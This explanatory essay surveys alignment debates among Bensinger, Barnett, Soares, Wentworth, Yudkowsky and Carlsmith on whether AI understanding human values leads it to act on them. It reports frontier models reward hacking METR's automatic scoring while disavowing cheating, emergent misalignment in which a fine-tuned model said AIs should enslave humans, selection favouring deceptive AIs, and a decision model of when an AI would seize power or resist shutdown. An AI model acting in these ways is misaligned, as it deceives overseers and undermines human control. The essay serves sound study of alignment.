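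An AI could learn to predict her choice for any particular order of arguments, since that is a fact about her. But "what she would think on reflection" doesn't specify the order. There is some evidence that this matters in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which Slovic and Tversky asked people about a puzzle involving gambles. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one answer.

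Carlsmith thinks people may care a great deal about extending a concept in "our" way, even if that way is complicated, poorly understood even by us, and not objectively correct. He accepts that different people may have different ways. If he is right, learning ethics is more like growing up in a particular culture than like learning physics. He expects advanced AI to be able to extend concepts as humans do, because a superintelligence would know how humans do it. He worries more about whether it would be disposed to do so when it acts.

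He also argues that the missing answers often matter less than they seem to. If it is unclear whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive, people who value life have less reason to care about it than about an ordinary living thing. An AI also does not need subtle philosophy to recognize that killing everyone or escaping from its developers' control is unacceptable. Manipulation is his main exception. Most people would care very much whether AI systems were controlling their opinions, but we have only a poorly developed idea of where persuasion becomes manipulation. An AI often could not resolve this by asking people, because its wording might determine their answer.

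A commenter finds Carlsmith too optimistic because philosophers disagree so much that many of their conclusions and methods must be wrong. Copying human philosophy would mean choosing one tradition for everyone or reproducing the whole range of disagreement, and the commenter considers neither acceptable. Another commenter doubts that developers should include reflective equilibrium in the definition of good philosophy, since some philosophers reject it. An AI that had learned the full range of human methods could predict the conclusions each leads to, but people would still have to decide which ones it should act on.

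## From representing the target to aiming at it

An AI that has learned what people want may still pursue something else. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to schedule appointments. The AI may accurately predict which patients the doctors would want to see first, and name them if asked, but still fill the calendar with short routine visits because its training rewarded the number of appointments. Understanding the doctors' wishes, reporting them and acting on them are different things, and evidence that an AI does one can be weak evidence that it does another.

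### The genie that knows what you meant

In a 2013 essay, Rob Bensinger, who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave this gap its slogan, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering the optimistic argument that an AI too stupid to understand "make people happy" would be too stupid to be dangerous, and that programmers could simply tell a smarter one to do what they mean.

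Bensinger's answer is that the programmers have to give the AI an aim while it is still too simple to understand "do what we mean". Once it can understand, it will judge any proposed change to its aim by the aim it already has. It may know that its makers wish they had built it differently and still have no reason to act on that knowledge.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes a MIRI research agenda that makes a similar point about people. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because it led to children. People can fully understand this and still use contraceptives.

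Bensinger assumed that developers would shape an AI's behavior before it understood human language well. Language models are developed in the opposite order. Pretraining gives a model a good grasp of human language before its developers train it to behave in any particular way, so the developers can refer to concepts it already has. This weakens Bensinger's argument about timing, but a model that understands an instruction may still have no motive to follow it.

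### What GPT-4 changed

Barnett grants that MIRI's researchers never said AI would fail to understand human values. He argues that they also expected it to be hard to produce an explicit function that scores outcomes about as an ordinary person would. An AI could understand values without providing such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to moral questions and usually does what its user intended. Barnett therefore expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about what it reports.

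Part of Barnett's evidence is a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares described the *Fantasia* scene where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Barnett doesn't expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at tasks like this. He suspects that MIRI expected AI to master language only just before it matched people's general abilities, which would have been too late to help. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect models to handle language so well so early.

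Bensinger replied that MIRI's examples were about getting complex content into an AI's goals, and that accurate beliefs about human values don't put it there. Developers could already ask a person whether an outcome was good, so he wondered what problem asking an AI instead would solve. Barnett answered that having the function in a computer is much more valuable. This seems right as far as it goes, since a model, unlike a person, can judge millions of cases during training.

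Soares replied that developers need a description of what is good that still leads to good outcomes when a powerful system optimizes for it. In his view, the hard part was never getting a model to answer moral questions as well as a person does, such as knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He expects small errors in a model's picture of how people reflect to grow into large differences in what the system does to the world. He also thinks that most of the difficulty lies in getting a powerful system to pursue any chosen target. Another participant added that GPT-4 is trained to give answers that raters approve of, so the value function expressed in its answers is still a proxy.

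The earlier tests on reworded moral scenarios partly support both sides. A model that sometimes misses the decisive word could still be useful for screening ordinary plans. It would be a poor target for a system that searches very widely for the highest score, because rare errors can spoil such a search. So whether a reported value function is adequate depends on which system developers connect it to.

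Barnett considers it unfair to demand better-than-human judgement, because Yudkowsky's story of the burning building asked only for the judgements the man himself would make. This is a reasonable complaint about the history of the argument, but a human judge would also be an unsafe target for a very strong search.

### Whether the world corrects aims

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect alignment to fail, argues that the gap between what an AI knows and what it wants might widen as it becomes more capable. Training can correct a false belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but an unwanted aim may produce the same behaviour as the intended one in every situation that training covers, and then nothing corrects it. Yudkowsky concludes that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations further than its good behaviour will.

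An obvious objection is that developers do penalize unwanted behaviour. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions. If a language model insults a user and a rater marks the answer down, training adjusts the weights that produced the insult, much as pretraining adjusts the weights behind a wrong guess at the next word. So the claim is false if it means that training never works against unwanted aims.

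A narrower version is more convincing. Training corrects an aim only if the aim affects behaviour, somebody examines that behaviour, and the examiner judges it correctly. Suppose the hospital AI's preference for short visits distorts one decision in 100, and auditors review one decision in 50 and recognize a distorted one half the time. Out of 10,000 decisions, 100 would be distorted, and the auditors would review about two of these and penalize about one. If the AI instead had a false belief about how long visits take, the length of every visit would provide a correction.

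The judges also make mistakes. Yudkowsky points out that human raters make systematic errors, so a system that learns their feedback faithfully learns the errors too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts a harmless example from OpenAI. A reward model scored answers that mentioned goblins or similar creatures higher than otherwise similar answers. Training on those scores was very effective at teaching models to mention such creatures, though nobody had chosen that behaviour, and the habit grew stronger when OpenAI used their outputs to train new models.

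Beliefs can also go uncorrected, particularly beliefs about rare events. But a system capable enough to improve itself has its own reasons to fix false beliefs, because they get in the way of almost any aim. It has no comparable reason to replace an aim that its developers dislike. People can correct the aim as long as they can spot the problem and retrain the system. In his list, Yudkowsky is pessimistic about this too, because he expects some problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous, and several to appear at once after a rapid gain in ability.

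### How noisy feedback might find the right concept

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes how imperfect feedback could still lead a network to aim at human values. Any data about what people want is only a proxy for what they want. Suppose the data is also so noisy that the raters' actual values and their particular process for producing ratings explain it equally well. Suppose too that developers use this data to further train a pretrained network that already has a simple embedding of human values. The easiest way for the network to score well may be to use that existing concept as a proxy for the developers' proxy.

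This works only if the data is good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how the rating process differs from them. Wentworth warns that there may be no such data. He expects most training objectives to be so bad that even a little data would distinguish them from real human values.

A simple model shows what the window depends on. Suppose the network already contains three concepts that could explain the ratings: politeness, what people value, and what these raters approve of. It uses the one that gives the shortest total description, which is the bits needed to pick out the concept plus the bits needed to record the ratings once the concept is known. Compared with values, politeness takes 10 fewer bits to pick out and the raters' approval takes 100 more. Random slips reverse 10% of the ratings. Apart from these slips, approval always predicts the rating, values predict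 it for 99% of answers, and politeness predicts it for 79%.

Each answer on which a concept predicts the wrong rating costs about 2.54 extra bits on average. After *n* ratings, values therefore beat politeness if 0.20 × 2.54*n* is more than 10, and approval beats values if 0.01 × 2.54*n* is more than 100. The table varies the noise and the extra length of the approval concept:

| Ratings reversed at random | Extra bits to pick out approval | Ratings needed before values beat politeness | Ratings after which approval beats values |
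|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | about 20 | about 3,900 |
| 40% | 100 | about 430 | about 85,000 |
| 10% | 10 | about 20 | about 390 |
| 10% | 0 | about 20 | almost none |

Random noise delays both changes by the same factor, so the upper limit stays 200 times the lower one. The ratio grows if raters make fewer systematic errors or if their approval is harder to describe. The last row is worrying because a model that has read a great deal about how people judge things may represent "what a rater would approve of" as simply as it represents what people value. In that case, more feedback favours the wrong concept from the beginning. The numbers are invented, and real training doesn't explicitly compare description lengths, so this calculation only shows what would have to be true for Wentworth's mechanism to work.

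Wentworth also suggests that developers might find a workable objective by trying several and keeping the AIs that seem to do what people want. This is risky because it selects for AIs that look right. He expects deception to be the main way the plan fails, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive.

He put the chance of success by this route at 10–20% if the pretrained network has a simple embedding of human values. He gave such an embedding a 70% chance, so the combined chance is 7–14%, which is consistent with his overall short-term estimate of about 10%. He thought the chance might be half that in the long term. He made these judgements in 2020, before anyone had trained today's assistants.

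If it did work, he would consider that a best case. The AI would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values, so it could design its successors without passing on a distorted aim. But nobody could reliably tell that it had worked. Wentworth has since written, in a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, that he doesn't expect ordinary machine-learning training to point an AI robustly in any direction its builders intend. He has more hope for methods such as finding the part of a system that searches for plans and giving that part a new target.

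### If the concepts do not translate

All of this assumes that the AI has a usable concept of what people want. In the same essay, Wentworth considers what would follow if human concepts could not be translated faithfully into an advanced AI's internal terms. It would be impossible to aim the AI at human values. It would also be impossible to get it to follow instructions reliably, because the meanings of the words would have no faithful counterparts inside it. An AI told to keep patients safe could act only on its own closest approximations of "patient" and "safe". Corrigibility would probably fail for the same reason, unless it turned out to be an exceptionally natural concept.

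Even an AI that wanted to keep humans around would preserve its own version of "human", so it might replace people with something that fitted its category and used fewer resources. Researchers looking inside it would find, at best, loose correlations that broke down in new situations. In such a world, Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable.

He admits that this version is oversimplified. A more realistic worry is that a faithful translation exists but is very long in the AI's terms, so developers would need great precision to instil it. In the model above, the concept of values would then take more bits to pick out than the raters' approval does, so feedback would never favour values.

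If most human concepts translate, and the translations are fairly short, all of these approaches become possible again. Wentworth thinks this is more likely, and gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about translation. That estimate is separate from the 10–20% he gave to noisy feedback.

The argument matters for proposals to avoid the difficulty of human values by building an AI that just follows instructions. Such an AI needs fewer human concepts and may be able to ask when it is unsure, but it still needs an accurate concept of what the person giving the instruction means.

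### Models that know better

There is direct evidence that a model can report a concept without acting on it. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks in software development and AI research and scores the results automatically. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring or the set-up, without solving the problem. When METR asked about this behavior, the models correctly said that it was not what the user wanted, and disavowed cheating.

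Unclear instructions are an unlikely explanation, because METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents to make sure the instructions were clear. Asking for the right behaviour may not be enough either. In one comparison in MIRI's review, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only methods the task's designer likely intended, though the increase may be due to chance.

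These results are strong evidence that a model can state human intentions without acting on them. They are weaker evidence about what the models want. A model may have learned to condemn cheating from one kind of training and to pass tests by any means from another, with little connecting the two. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 essay compares a model to an actor, who can play a serial killer convincingly without any urge to kill. Another adds that an actor playing Abraham Lincoln behaves like Lincoln on the film set but differently when dealing with the police. On this view, the model disavows cheating in some situations and cheats in others, and both are genuine parts of its behaviour.

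Training can also affect much more than the behaviour it targets. In 2025, Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave clearly hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including the claim that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

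A comparison in the same study helps explain this change. Betley and co-authors trained another copy on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user said it was for a computer security class. That copy didn't change in the same way, so the code alone wasn't responsible. The effect depended on what writing the code implied about the assistant. In the first case, it implied that the assistant would quietly harm someone who trusted it.

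Later in 2025, Wang and co-authors at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the models. They compared activations before and after this kind of training and found features that correspond to characters with bad intentions. The feature with the strongest effect was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made a model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's good conduct.

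This resembles Wentworth's mechanism, but with an unwelcome result. The model already had a representation of a malicious character, and strengthening it may have fit the new data more easily than learning a narrow rule about security flaws. The finding is also somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that training on a small amount of good behaviour can also draw on a broader concept of good character. In both cases, the concept that training picks up depends on details that developers can easily overlook.

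### Evidence of good generalization

In his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that people who worry about alignment often count only the evidence on one side. They treat bizarre behaviour, such as that of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, as a sign that alignment is hard, but they don't treat the rarity of such episodes as a sign that it is easier than they thought. He says they should also take into account that simple training on human ratings has produced assistants that behave fairly well on many inputs unlike those in training.

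Carlsmith also sees an important difference between AI training and natural selection. Evolution could not have made people care about spreading their genes as such, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model has concepts of honesty, helpfulness and harm from an early stage, so later training can build on them. Most of the bad behaviour seen so far also has fairly recognizable aims, such as completing a task, acting out a character or avoiding shutdown. When he wrote, Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had turned against people in pursuit of some strange long-term goal.

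This evidence is real, but it comes from systems that people could still mostly supervise. A model that behaved well only because it expected to be checked would have produced much of the same evidence. Carlsmith himself says it is too early to be casually comfortable. He finds some published transcripts of models' reasoning creepy and thinks it quite plausible that powerful AIs will have motivations that are strange in important ways.

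The dispute is hard to settle partly because the pessimists' case has no agreed statement. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that they have no single standard argument to respond to, and therefore take on a recent book by Yudkowsky and Soares. (The three work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer.)

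### Whether safe motivations have to be human-like

That book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is also Carlsmith's main target. He reconstructs its central argument roughly as follows:

1. AIs built with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most like is worthless by human standards.
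3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over and create that world.
4. So if people build superintelligence with such methods, it will take over and create a worthless world.

Carlsmith has doubts about the first premise, but he is willing to suppose that it is true. Nor does he dispute here that value is fragile when an AI optimizes hard for long-term goals. His reply is that developers don't need to build an AI that anyone would trust with that much power. They need one that follows instructions and reliably rejects options such as resisting shutdown or seizing control. (Carlsmith now works at Anthropic, which develops such systems. He wrote the essay shortly before he started there and says that he speaks only for himself.)

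He separates several things that affect whether an AI would try to seize power. One can put a simplified version in symbols. Let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, *A* how much the AI prefers success to the best option it is allowed, *F* how much worse than that option it considers a failed attempt, and *I* its aversion to the act itself. It makes the attempt only if

*pA* − (1 − *p*)*F* > *I*.

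If success is certain and the AI has no aversion to the act, any ambition is enough. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume something close to this. Suppose instead that *A* = 1, *F* = 3 and the chance of success is 50%. The left side is −1, so the AI declines even with no aversion. At a 99% chance of success, the left side is 0.96, and only a larger aversion would stop it. Strange drives therefore don't lead to disaster by themselves, and developers can reduce the danger by limiting the AI's options as well as shaping its motivations.

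Developers can also try to limit an AI's ambition. Carlsmith thinks AIs that care only about the near future would be useful for many jobs, including monitoring other AIs and helping with alignment research. Companies will want some systems that plan over years, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build one that cares about the whole future of the universe. An AI might also pursue a long-term result because someone told it to, without valuing that result for its own sake.

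The aversion Carlsmith has in mind applies to actions, not their consequences. An honest person refuses to lie now even if refusing will predictably lead her to tell five lies later, because she isn't trying to minimize the number of lies. Similarly, an AI could reject an action because it breaks an instruction, even if obeying means being shut down and following no more instructions. Such an AI needs to recognize and reject the dangerous options it actually encounters, but it doesn't need a complete or human-like account of what makes a future good. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough for real use even though it misclassifies carefully altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

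Yudkowsky agrees that an AI of this kind is a more realistic aim than one with perfect values, but still considers it unworkable. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. He compares training it to accept shutdown with training a system that has learned arithmetic to give 555 as the answer to 222 + 222, as a special case. The exception may hold on the training examples and then fail on new problems.

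Carlsmith answers that intelligence doesn't force an agent to always pursue one fixed goal, and that the arguments for the opposite view are weak. This is a persuasive reply to the claim that such an AI is impossible, but he takes a more practical version of the worry seriously. If someone tells an AI to make money without breaking the law, the ban makes the task harder, so the AI has a reason to plan around it. It may look for a strategy that the ban happens not to cover.

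The more plans the AI considers, the more accurate its concepts have to be. If its concept of a forbidden action misses a few rare cases, that hardly matters when it considers only ten plans. If it searches through tens of thousands, it will probably find a plan that falls into one of those cases, as in the earlier example of the learned score, and it may prefer that plan precisely because the ban doesn't rule it out. Carlsmith's proposal tolerates errors much better than a plan to hand the future to a perfect AI, but it tolerates fewer as systems search more widely.

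He acknowledges that strange motivations would make these failures harder to predict, and that his argument doesn't deal with AIs that fake good behaviour. Developers would also have to succeed the first time an AI has a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm. He is less hopeful about superintelligence than about systems somewhat more capable than today's, which could help with alignment research. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to refuse power if they are smarter than people and have alien drives, and he wants any period in which people have to do so to be short.
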